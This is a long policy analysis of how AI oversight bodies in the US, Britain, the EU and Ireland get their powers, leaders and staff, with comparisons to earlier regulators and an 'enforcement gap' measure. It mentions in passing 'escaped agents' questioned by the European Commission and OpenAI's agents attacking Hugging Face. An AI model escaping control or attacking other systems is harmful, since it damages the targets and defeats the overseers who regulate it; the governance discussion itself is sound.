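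The Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive practices might give these promises some force anyway, since the commission has long treated broken public promises about privacy as deceptive. A developer that advertised its outside auditor and then ignored the auditor might face the same claim. The commission would have to show that the promise misled customers in a way that mattered to them, which is easier for a privacy policy than for an auditor most customers have never heard of.

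Five days after the accord, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group to coordinate federal work on AI. His social media post, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

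The Force's legal basis is the president's authority to organise his own administration. All four leaders already hold other demanding posts, according to the biographies in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, and Trump's post mentioned no staff or budget. The group's first task is to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what role the government should play in overseeing it. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027. The group will also review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and recommend better responses, including some under agencies' existing powers.

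Those existing powers are the Force's most important asset, but the Force does not hold them itself. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead the Force, but his role does not give it the commission's power to demand documents. If Clayton wants a developer's records, the commission must ask for them itself, for a purpose its own statute allows.

The Justice Department works with the Force in a similar way. On 5 November it announced a task force drawn from existing parts of the department, including the FBI. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. The task force will coordinate investigations and advise on which cases deserve priority, but it will enforce the same laws against fraud or hacking that prosecutors already had.

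The Force soon went beyond coordination, saying on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). To make this a legal duty, an agency would have to rely on an existing law, most obviously the Defense Production Act, which was apparently the basis of Biden's reporting rule. Companies may well report anyway, because they want government contracts and, after June, they know what an angry Commerce Department can do. They would then be obeying the administration in general, and a later president could easily waive the demand.

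At the end of November 2026, the Force was well placed to instruct the rest of the government but poorly placed to examine a model. The British institute had over a hundred people who knew how to test a model, but no authority over any agency or company. Clayton can borrow CAISI's testers if Commerce agrees, but CAISI has one-eighth of the British institute's budget, so they will be able to do less.

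### Should Britain give its institute legal powers?

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Once in office, its ministers avoided the subject. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). When a member of the House of Lords asked in October about binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra began her reply from the same principle.

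These replies did not really answer the question. An existing regulator can oversee an employer's recruitment software, because the harm happens when the employer uses it. The institute, however, tests a handful of models for dangers such as help with a biological weapon, and no British regulator supervises the person who might misuse them. Clark's reply included the word "most", which allows for these models to be exceptions.

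In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a new regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), draws on more than 70 written submissions and ten sessions of oral evidence. The committee objected that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Its press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that British regulators cannot test a system before its release or block one that poses unacceptable risks. The new regulator would set codes of practice, require transparency and punish wrongdoing, and some high-risk systems would need approval in advance.

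The committee's evidence makes a better case for a regulator than for a stronger institute. Its examples include the profiling of prisoners, software that flags workers for discipline, and facial recognition in public places. These are serious, but a power to examine an unreleased frontier model would do little about any of them. Still, after more than a year's work, the cross-party group did not think voluntary cooperation was enough.

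Ritchie argues more directly for a law on frontier models. Developers have already accepted voluntary principles, agreed in Seoul, that include testing before release, so a law could begin by enforcing those principles. It would also be more efficient to make a few developers, rather than thousands of business customers, responsible for a model's resistance to manipulation. Ritchie compares this to cars, where the law regulates how people drive and also requires manufacturers to fit seatbelts.

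The best argument against such a law is that it could damage the institute's good relationship with developers. At present a developer can show the institute an embarrassing result and ask for help. If the institute could use the same result to delay a launch or support a fine, the developer's lawyers would want to read every message first. They might allow the developer to share only what the law required, in the required form, and on the last permitted day. Formal requests could replace the conversations between engineers that tests now depend on. Since frontier models change every few months, even a modest delay could make the results useless.

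The European Commission's experience gives this argument some support. It formally questioned companies about escaped agents but still lacked an overall picture, perhaps because the companies lacked one too. Its legal power to ask questions did not give it the kind of understanding that the British institute gets from running the tests itself.

Ritchie responds to the objection by proposing to keep the two bodies separate. A new regulator would hold the powers, while the institute would go on testing and advising, with strict limits on what it could pass to the regulator. Companies already trust the institute not to share their secrets with the competition and communications regulators. But the stricter the limits, the less the regulator would learn from the best testers in the government. If the institute discovered that a model could help with a biological weapon, almost nobody would want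 it to keep quiet. The law would need an exception for severe dangers, and developers would then wonder how broadly officials might interpret it.

Under voluntary access, developers can avoid tests that might reveal dangers. Ritchie suggests that a developer who learns of a new danger from the institute may become easier to sue for negligence, since it can no longer claim ignorance. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against the test. Good results also make better publicity than bad ones, so developers have more to gain from testing while their models are fairly harmless. Ritchie worries that a voluntary system that works in good times will fail when a government most needs it. Three years of cooperation can't settle this, because most of it took place when models were less dangerous than they are now.

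The refusals of September 2026 are the best evidence available, and they do not fully support either side's argument. Anthropic appears to have withheld its model because its own government asked it to. Britain had no regulator for it to fear, and as far as anyone knows, it was not trying to hide bad results.

Whether a British law would have changed the outcome depends on the model. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol were commercial products, and a law could have made testing by the institute a condition of selling them in Britain. The White House request had no legal force, so the companies could have replied that British law required the testing. They could also have postponed the British launch, and British customers would have blamed the law. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so there was no British sale to which Parliament could attach a condition. If the Commerce Department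 had sent another export control letter instead of a request, an American company would have obeyed it over British law.

Legal powers would thus have been most useful against informal pressure when developers wanted to sell the model in Britain. That is a smaller benefit than the campaigners hope for, but it covers most of the models that British people use. Ritchie adds that a government with its own law has something to trade in later negotiations, though Narayan succeeded in October with only persuasion.

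The government sounded more willing to regulate AI in the autumn of 2026, but its legal position did not change. Narayan told Reuters that he would consider regulation to require testing before release if it seemed useful, and in his October speech he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society, replied that he had announced no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that the government could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

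The bill that ministers did promise to pass in November deals with cybersecurity and would make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's systems, the hospital would have to report the attack, but the company that built the agent could still refuse to let the institute examine the agent.

In his October speech, Narayan compared the present moment with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, he said, but they had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. He concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. The four inspectors had both, since the act that created their posts also let them enter any mill while it was working. Narayan has at least 100 experts, but they have no such power and must wait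 to be invited.

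## What happens when the law exists but the leader, staff or designated authority does not?

Much of the European Union has the opposite problem from Britain. The AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and provides for inspections and heavy fines, but in November 2026 more than half of the member states still had not settled who would enforce it.

Article 70 of the Act requires each state to have two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems that are on sale or in use, and can ask for documents, test a system and fine the company responsible. A notifying authority approves the certifiers that must inspect some products, such as certain biometric systems, before they go on sale. One market surveillance authority in each country also acts as the single point of contact for the Commission and the public. The states had until 2 August 2025 to name all these authorities.

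In March 2026 the Commission's list of contact points covered eight of the 27 member states, as Marcelin notes. On 17 June the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that keeps a public tracker of the Act, counted nine states with both kinds of authority, twelve that had appointed one or made a proposal, and six with neither. The latest count, from Politico in November and relayed by 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), found sixteen states late, of which six had chosen nobody and ten had made only preliminary decisions. If the two counts used the same definitions, only two more states appointed both kinds of authority between June and November.

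Politico's list of six countries that had not designated authorities is probably inaccurate. It includes Hungary, although a 2025 Hungarian decree appointed a minister and the national accreditation authority. It omits Estonia, whose minister for digital affairs said in November that the decisions might come at the start of the next parliament's term. Counts can differ because some sources may treat a decree, a bill or a minister's announcement as a designation while others do not.

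The Estonian minister, Liisa Pakosta, partly blamed the EU for rewriting its AI rules while her government was trying to apply them, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. She would also prefer a single authority for the whole EU, which gives her little reason to hurry. In other countries, the delay looks more like ordinary lawmaking. Germany's cabinet adopted its bill in February 2026, but in June it still had to pass both houses of parliament. Poland chose to create a new commission, and its lower house voted for the necessary law only in June. Spain founded an AI supervisory agency in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act, but its remaining arrangements were still in a draft law.

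Dividing the work among many bodies does not always make a state slow to designate its authorities, even though every regulator has to agree on its share. Finland and Ireland both divided the work among many existing regulators and had designated their authorities by June. The Dutch draft also involves many bodies, with ten authorities, and a Latvian report suggests twelve to fourteen.

All 27 states have named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under Article 77 of the Act, such as ombudsmen and data protection authorities. This was presumably easier than choosing a market surveillance authority, because the bodies already existed and a government only had to send the Commission a list. Choosing a market surveillance authority means deciding which ministry gains influence, who pays, and who may enter a company's offices.

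Since February 2025, the Act has banned most software that reads workers' emotions from their faces, including in Austria. Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator has a service desk that supports implementation. But if an employer there installs the banned software, no Austrian market surveillance authority can inspect it or impose a fine under the Act. The data protection authority might step in under its own law if the case falls within it.

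### Ireland's authorities, powers and AI Office

Ireland designated its competent authorities in stages. The government announced eight in March 2025 and gave the decision legal effect on 29 July, four days before the deadline, according to Matheson's *Ireland adopts distributed model for AI oversight*. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI office to be central authority for EU act* (2025) reports that there were 15 by September.

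Ireland's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* (Irish Statute Book) make the enterprise minister the point of contact, name the notifying authorities, and assign areas of work to the market surveillance authorities, such as financial services to the Central Bank. They contain no power to enter a building, demand a file or impose a fine. A law firm's commentary on Mondaq (2026) notes that the authorities needed national legislation for those powers. So for a year, the Central Bank could question a lender about its credit software under banking law but had no Irish procedure for punishing a breach of the AI Act.

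The government published an outline of the missing law in February 2026 and the bill itself on 17 June. Under the outline, the new AI Office of Ireland would have been both the point of contact and a market surveillance authority. Under the bill, the office would only coordinate the other regulators, keep a register of incidents, advise the minister and promote AI. According to another commentary on Mondaq (2026), Article 70(2) requires the point of contact to be a market surveillance authority, so Ireland would not comply with the Act it was implementing.

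The minister promised to correct this by secondary legislation before 2 August. Parliament passed the bill without amendment, the president signed it on 21 July, and the correction was still "expected in the coming weeks", according to Mondaq's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 Signed Into Law* (2026). In December, law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) described the office as a coordinator and counted 15 market surveillance authorities, the same number as before the law, which suggests the designation had not happened. The practical harm is probably small, since even under the first plan the office would have had no sector of its own to supervise.

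The more serious complaint was about money. In October 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, prepared to tell a parliamentary committee that the planned office should be independent of the enterprise department and have its own budget, a commissioner and enough technical experts, according to RTÉ's *Call for national AI office to be independent of government*. The council got its independent office, and the minister must fund it from money that parliament votes. The February outline would also have let the regulators that do the inspecting charge a levy on the companies they regulate, but the bill dropped the levy, and the minister told the upper house that the regulators would use their existing budgets.

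Irish rights bodies face a similar difficulty. Nine of them, including the data protection authority, are on the Commission's list under Article 77. According to the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), such a body can ask a market surveillance authority to arrange a test of a high-risk system when the documents are not enough. The body must first set out in writing which rights the system may have infringed. Someone has to read the technical documents to write that request, so an ombudsman without an AI specialist might never use this power.

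Ireland filled the leading posts quickly. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) announced on 30 July that Paul Byrne, who had worked on regulation and AI at the Medical Council, would be the first chief executive. The chairwoman and board followed on 5 August, as The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026) reports. The Act lets the minister choose the day the office comes into existence, so that it can finish hiring before it takes on its duties. There was little time for that, because the president signed the Act only twelve days before the EU's date of 2 August.

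The Act came into force on 31 July and gave the regulators the powers they had lacked. Their officers may inspect premises without warning, buy products under a false identity, and demand a system's training data and sometimes its source code. A company that refuses them access commits an offence. Mondaq's *Ireland's New AI Enforcement Framework* describes the usual process for imposing a fine. An officer investigates and refers the case to an independent adjudicator, who decides whether there was a breach and proposes the amount. The regulator then adopts or rejects the finding, and the High Court must confirm it.

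The AI Office supervises nobody itself, but it appoints the adjudicators whom most of the Irish regulators need to impose fines. If the office had no leadership to appoint adjudicators, the regulators could still inspect companies and prohibit dangerous systems, but most could not complete the process of imposing a fine. The Central Bank still could, because it uses its own older procedure.

Ireland's media regulator probably could not yet enforce the EU's ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, when the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The Irish government had approved the drafting of amendments to make the regulator responsible for the ban only in November, according to The Journal's *Media regulator to monitor breaches by AI that generates nude images*, so the law was unlikely to be ready in time.

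### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The Act's heaviest duties fall on suppliers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI inside products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before the first deadline and moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

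In its proposal, the Commission blamed late standards, late guidance and late national authorities. Standards matter because the Act's wording is general. For instance, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and a technical standard would tell an engineer how to measure accuracy and what to record. A supplier that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission had asked the European standards organisations to finish by April 2025, but they were far from ready. The Commission also missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

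A country without a notifying authority also cannot approve certifiers, so suppliers that need a certificate must wait for a certifier in another country. If there is no market surveillance authority, nobody in the country can tell suppliers how it will apply the rules or notice when suppliers ignore them.

The missing authorities helped to justify the postponement, but the missing standards were probably the stronger reason. A company can obey a clear rule that nobody enforces, but it struggles to obey one that nobody has yet translated into engineering terms, a problem that affected suppliers in every country. Business lobbying also played a part. In July 2025 more than forty European executives, including those of Airbus and ASML, publicly asked for a two-year pause.

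Governments' delays had helped justify postponing the rules, and the changes to the rules then gave Pakosta an explanation for being slow. The Commission had first wanted the duties to start only once it had confirmed that standards and guidance were available, with the later dates as a deadline. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin in December 2027 whether or not every state has an inspector.

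### What the Commission did about an earlier law

The same thing had already happened with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It required every member state to name a Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator for platforms, by 17 February 2024. In May 2025 the Commission decided to take Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland and Portugal to the EU's Court of Justice. Poland had not designated a coordinator, and the other four had designated one without giving it the powers it needed. None of the five had set penalties. Ireland was in roughly the same position as those four under the AI Act at the end of 2025, with authorities chosen but not yet given the powers they needed.

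If a country's coordinator has no powers, users have no effective way to complain about smaller platforms based there. The coordinator also cannot properly do work reserved for coordinators, such as approving researchers to study platforms' internal data. The largest platforms had less to gain from the gap, because the Commission supervises them itself and had opened an investigation of X before the deadline. The AI Act divides the work in a similar way and puts the Commission in charge of general-purpose models, so OpenAI's models are still supervised even if Austria has no authority in place.

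Legal action puts pressure on a government, but it cannot make a parliament pass a law or a president sign it. Poland's parliament eventually passed a law to implement the Digital Services Act, but President Karol Nawrocki vetoed it in January 2026 because he considered it a threat to free speech. The EU Court of Justice can declare that a state has broken EU law, but the Commission usually has to bring a second case before the state pays anything.

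The Commission decided to sue over the Digital Services Act just under fifteen months after that act's deadline. The same period after the AI Act's deadline ended in late October 2026. In November, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, was still asking the Commission to open formal proceedings against the late states, although the Commission had told Estonia to hurry. The Commission may have found it awkward to take legal action against governments over an act it was amending.

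### A bureau without a director

In Europe, several things were usually missing at once, so the effect of lacking a leader is easier to see in two American bodies that Congress had already given a legal basis.

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, after the financial crisis, to protect people who borrow money or use banks. In July 2011 it inherited some powers from older regulators, including the power to examine large banks. Its most important new power was to supervise lenders that are not banks, such as payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans to be repaid on the borrower's next payday. The law let the treasury secretary run the bureau until the Senate confirmed a director.

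In January 2011 the inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve advised that the Treasury secretary, who had temporary authority over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, could use only the powers transferred from older regulators. His authority came from the part of the law that made those transfers, and the bureau's new powers were in other parts. By the end of the year the bureau had more than 700 employees and secure funding from the Federal Reserve, but no director. Its examiners could inspect a large bank that made payday loans, but not a nonbank shop that made the same loans.

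Republican senators refused to confirm anyone unless Congress weakened the director's position, and in December 2011 they blocked Richard Cordray, President Obama's nominee. On 4 January 2012 Obama appointed him without a vote, using the president's power to fill posts during a Senate recess. The bureau launched its supervision of non-bank lenders the next day, so evidently its staff had prepared everything and the lack of a director was the only obstacle.

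The appointment itself proved legally doubtful. In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Obama's appointments to the National Labor Relations Board on the same day were invalid because the Senate had been away for only three days. That board had to reconsider many of its decisions. The consumer bureau was less affected because the Senate had confirmed Cordray in July 2013 and he had then formally approved his earlier actions. A federal appeals court accepted this approval in *CFPB v. Gordon* (2016), a case against a lawyer who had sold bogus mortgage help. If the Senate had never confirmed Cordray, every company the bureau acted against in those eighteen months would have had a good argument in court.

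A director can also stop the work of a body that otherwise has everything it needs. In February 2025, Russell Vought, the new acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, told its roughly 1,700 employees to stop almost all of their work, even though the bureau's statute had not changed.

### A board without members

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews whether American counterterrorism programmes respect people's privacy. Congress first placed it inside the White House. One member resigned in 2007 after White House officials heavily edited the board's report. A law passed that August made the board an independent agency with five Senate-confirmed members.

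The old members' terms ended in January 2008, and the Senate confirmed no new ones until August 2012, so the strengthened board had no members for four and a half years. Throughout this time the government was collecting the telephone records of millions of Americans, the kind of programme Congress had designed the board to examine.

The board could not start properly even with four confirmed members, because the law gave the power to hire staff to the chair, and the Senate did not confirm David Medine as chair until May 2013. A month later Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the telephone programme. By January 2014 the board had investigated the programme and concluded that it lacked an adequate legal basis. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year. A working board might have reached that conclusion years earlier, but it is hard to know whether anyone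 would have told the board about the programme or listened to its findings.

The board has also lost members after it started work. From early 2017 to October 2018, it had fewer than the three it needs for a quorum, the minimum number for official decisions. During this period Congress fixed one of the earlier problems with a short provision that allowed the remaining members to hire staff by unanimous vote if there was no chair.

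On 27 January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving one Republican and an empty seat. Two of the three sued. A federal judge ruled in May that their dismissal was unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling while it considered the case. Without a quorum the board could not adopt reports or issue advice in its own name. The staff could finish some existing work, and in May they published a staff report on facial recognition at airports. It could give readers the same facts as a board report, but a security agency could more easily discount it as the opinion of a few employees.

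Legislative drafters can prevent some of this. The Irish Act allows an acting chief executive during a vacancy and lets the AI Office's board keep working with an empty seat as long as it has a quorum. It also requires the minister to explain to parliament any removal of the chief executive. An equivalent rule allowing an acting director would have put payday lenders under supervision almost six months sooner.

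### Too few people to carry out the law

The effect of a staff shortage is harder to isolate, because an understaffed office usually does part of its work, but late. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University, provides the best evidence on AI. It examines whether US federal agencies did what three binding measures required: the AI in Government Act of 2020 and two executive orders, one on American leadership in AI and one on the government's own use of it.

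The researchers read these texts line by line, listed 45 requirements, and searched public sources for evidence that the agencies had met each one. They could verify fewer than 40 percent. They also checked which of up to 220 agencies had published the required lists of the AI systems they used. Nearly half had not, including some that demonstrably used machine learning.

This method can miss work that an agency did but never published, so the true rate of compliance was probably higher. This limitation does not apply to the lists, which the agencies had to publish. The study also does not separate a lack of staff from a lack of interest among senior officials. The researchers suspected both, but the two are hard to tell apart from outside when a report is missing.

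Two of the missed deadlines fell to offices that had a legal basis and a head, but probably too few AI specialists. The 2020 act required the government's personnel office to identify the skills that federal AI work needs, so that agencies could recruit for them. The office published its list in July 2023, about a year late. The budget office was supposed to give agencies guidance on using AI by September 2021, but issued it in March 2024. Agencies that needed AI specialists were waiting for instructions from both offices.

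A follow-up from Stanford in January 2025 found better compliance. By then, President Biden had ordered the agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and most of the large ones had done so quickly. But many of these officers already had another senior job, so an agency could fill the post without gaining any staff time. The improvement suggests that giving a named official a deadline helps, even before agencies hire many more staff.

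The European AI Office had a leader early on. The Commission created the office by its own decision in January 2024, before the AI Act became law, and Lucilla Sioli, a Commission official, became its first head that June. The Commission planned for more than 140 staff, including technology specialists and economists. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates general-purpose models had 36 people when the office's powers over those models took effect in August 2026. The British institute, which has no such powers, has over a hundred technical staff. This comparison somewhat overstates the British advantage, because the British figure includes researchers whose job is not testing models and the AI Office can hire outside experts.

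Recruitment is difficult, and a larger budget would only partly help. The Commission normally hires EU citizens on a public pay scale, while people who can test frontier models can earn several times as much at the companies that build them.

Despite its small team, the office used its new powers within four weeks, sending formal questions about safety to leading developers and asking more than 30 companies for missing information about their training data, Mondaq reports. A few lawyers can send much the same letter to 30 companies, but testing even one frontier model for dangerous abilities takes a team of engineers, who may have to start again when the developer releases the next version. An understaffed office is therefore likely to rely on what companies tell it, which is a problem because its main questions concern things they would rather not discuss.

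### Which shortage stops which task?

| What was missing | Example | What stopped | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A designated authority | Austria since August 2025 | Inspections and fines under the AI Act | Advice to companies; enforcement of older laws |
| Powers for the authority | Ireland, July 2025 to July 2026 | Fines under the AI Act | Supervision under older laws |
| A director | US consumer bureau, 2011 | Supervision of non-bank lenders | Examination of large banks |
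| All board members | US privacy board, 2008–2012 | All of the board's work | Nothing |
| A quorum | US privacy board in 2025 | Official reports and advice | Work by staff |
| Enough staff | US agencies; European AI Office | Nothing completely, but much work came late or is likely to | Letters, appointments, simple publications |

A missing leader stops work most abruptly where the law gives a power to one particular person or requires a vote. The consumer bureau lost only the powers that the treasury secretary could not use, while the privacy board lost all of its powers because only its members could exercise them. A vacancy does less damage at an institute whose deputy can act in the head's place. How much an AI oversight body can do without a head therefore depends largely on whether its founding law allows an acting one.

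A government can tolerate a staff shortage more easily than a missing leader or an undesignated authority, which perhaps makes the shortage more dangerous. A vacant director's post makes the news, and a company can challenge a decision made without legal authority. But if a staff of 36 has no time to run a test, nobody can challenge that in court.

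## Should a regulator's powers begin before the rules it enforces?

The last clauses of a bill often set the dates when officials may begin to use their powers and when companies must begin to comply. These dates can be a year or more apart. Companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU had legal duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them. By contrast, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, could demand information from internet platforms more than a year before their main safety duties began.

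### Four orders of events

A regulator may be set up before the law it will enforce, as a shadow body with no legal powers yet. It can recruit engineers, study the companies it expects to supervise and draft guidance, but those companies don't have to answer its letters.

Parliament may grant the regulator powers before it imposes duties on companies. The regulator can then compel companies to answer questions before they have to change how they work. If powers and duties start on the same day, the law is easy to follow, but an unprepared regulator falls behind immediately. If duties start first, companies must comply before the regulator can check on them.

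One law can contain several of these sequences. The EU AI Act's requirement that chatbots identify themselves as machines took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day the AI Office and national authorities began enforcement, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act's rules for general-purpose models had taken effect a year earlier.

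### Measuring the enforcement gap

The enforcement gap is the time during which companies have a duty that nobody can enforce:

enforcement gap = the larger of zero and (start of powers + time to build capacity − start of duties)

If a regulator starts building capacity only when its powers begin, the time this takes delays enforcement. Suppose duties start in January, powers start in April, and the regulator then needs three months to hire inspectors. It can enforce the rules from July, six months after the duties started. Hiring the inspectors before April would cut this gap to three months. Starting the powers the previous July would eliminate it, because the regulator would be ready in October, before the duties started.

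The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*. The Commission's powers to enforce them began exactly a year later, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), so the AI Office could not have enforced them for the first twelve months, however well prepared it was. The office sent its first binding requests for information in late August 2026, nearly thirteen months after the duties began.

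The gap was longer for testing models. In mid-September, more than thirteen months after the duties began, the Commission was still building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It could hire outside experts in the meantime.

| Rules | Preparation began | Powers began | Duties began | Gap if the regulator is ready at once |
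|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models released since August 2025 | January 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2025 | 12 months |
| EU, general-purpose models released earlier | January 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | None |
| UK digital markets | April 2021 | 1 January 2025 | After designation, so October 2025 at the earliest | None |
| UK online safety | December 2020 | January 2024, for information | 17 March 2025 | None |
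| India, data protection | November 2025 | May 2027, with a small exception | May 2027 | None |
| New York, frontier AI | 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | None |

The measure covers only the length of the gap, not how much harm companies do during it. It is also zero when a government has imposed no duties, so Britain's enforcement gap for digital markets would have stayed at zero if it had never passed a law.

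### The EU's year of duties without enforcement

The Commission published much of its guidance just before companies had to comply. A voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, came out on 10 July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, though the safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Guidelines on which models the rules cover followed a few days before the duties began, together with a template for the summary of training data that every provider must publish. The guidelines use the amount of computation in training as a rough test. A model that can generate language, for instance, counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations.

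Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that, for the next year, the AI Office could not compel providers. It held informal compliance dialogues with them instead. The Commission had promised that the office would assume good faith and offer help with compliance if a company signed the code but did not carry out all of it immediately. The promise was reasonable because a company could hardly have built new safety procedures in the three weeks after the code appeared.

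The disadvantage became obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about three weeks before the Commission's powers began. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded with "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Earlier powers might not have helped much, because lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model still in testing. But the Commission could at least have required OpenAI to answer questions about the models it was already selling in Europe.

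On 31 July the Commission announced that 38 more people would join the AI Office to monitor companies, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. It had also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints from users. In August the office asked leading developers about their models' security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. On 9 October Commissioner Henna Virkkunen met the Act's panel of independent scientists to discuss the escaped agents, Punto Informatico reports. OpenAI and Anthropic received further questions in November. The Commission has not announced any fine under these rules.

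According to Mondaq, the more than 30 companies that received requests about missing training data summaries had also not joined the informal dialogues. This suggests that the year of dialogue worked mainly on companies that were willing to talk. The evidence is limited, however, because some of the 30 may have had only models released before August 2025. The Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring those models into compliance, so their summaries would not have been overdue.

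A gap also matters more for some duties than for others. A provider that failed to publish its summary in 2025 was still in breach in September 2026, when the Commission could act. But if a provider did not report a serious incident in March 2026, the breach may have ended before any penalty existed, and a fine could be challenged. A legislature that wants to give companies a year to practise should therefore start with duties that leave a record, such as documentation, and avoid a gap for incident reports.

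### What a shadow body can and cannot prepare

Britain's Digital Markets Unit had one of the longest shadow periods of any recent regulator. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the competition regulator, launched the unit in April 2021 to supervise the largest technology companies under a law that ministers had promised. The government introduced the bill two years later, Parliament passed it in May 2024, and the unit's powers began on 1 January 2025.

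The CMA opened its first investigation under the new law on 14 January. In October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, and then Apple and Google in mobile platforms. This status allows the CMA to impose rules of conduct on them. Each investigation had to finish within nine months, which is a short time to understand a company like Google from scratch.

The authority could build on its year-long study of Apple's and Google's mobile businesses in 2021 and 2022, for which the Enterprise Act 2002 let it demand documents. The new unit had no powers of its own, but it belonged to a regulator that did. A separate shadow body would have had to rely on whatever the companies chose to show it.

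The preparation was useful, but it did not protect anyone by itself. The first designation came four and a half years after the launch, and the CMA then had to take further decisions before Google or Apple had new rules to follow. A minister can also cite a shadow body as proof of progress, which may make the law seem less urgent.

*Germany unprepared as EU AI Act enters enforcement phase* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that Hamburg's data protection authority began training staff to test complex AI systems before it had a role under the AI Act. Germany had just missed the August 2025 deadline for naming its authorities under the Act. Thomas Fuchs, the head of the Hamburg authority, wanted the government to name them quickly and to include data protection authorities.

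Hamburg risked training for a role it would not get. Three months earlier, Kroet's *Three months before deadline, EU countries not ready for AI oversight* had reported that the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy, was the likely choice. The training would still be useful, because existing law lets Hamburg investigate AI systems that process personal data, and it had already questioned Meta about its AI tools. A shadow body should perhaps spend its first money on skills like these, which it can use whatever the parliament decides.

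The British government created the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018 and intended it to become independent, but it never did. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) argues that this made the centre less effective. A shadow body therefore needs a date by which the government will either give it powers or close it.

### Early powers in Britain and India

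Ofcom knew from December 2020 that it would probably regulate online safety. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and Ofcom's power to demand information began in January 2024. Platforms had to start protecting users from illegal content on 17 March 2025, and further duties to protect children began that July. For fourteen months, Ofcom could therefore demand information from companies that did not yet have to meet the main safety duties.

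Ofcom published its first draft codes on illegal content in November 2023, before it had these powers, but it could use them while it finished those codes and wrote the ones on children. It could also demand the user numbers it needed to work out which platforms would have extra duties. On the day the first safety duties began, it opened an enforcement programme on file-sharing services that criminals use to distribute images of child sexual abuse.

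India's Data Protection Board gets its powers to hold inquiries and impose penalties in May 2027, when the main duties of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 take effect. The government brought the sections that create the board into force eighteen months earlier, in November 2025. A small exception to the May 2027 start began in November 2026 and concerns consent managers, companies that help people control who may use their data. The board therefore has time to prepare but little power to gather facts while it does so.

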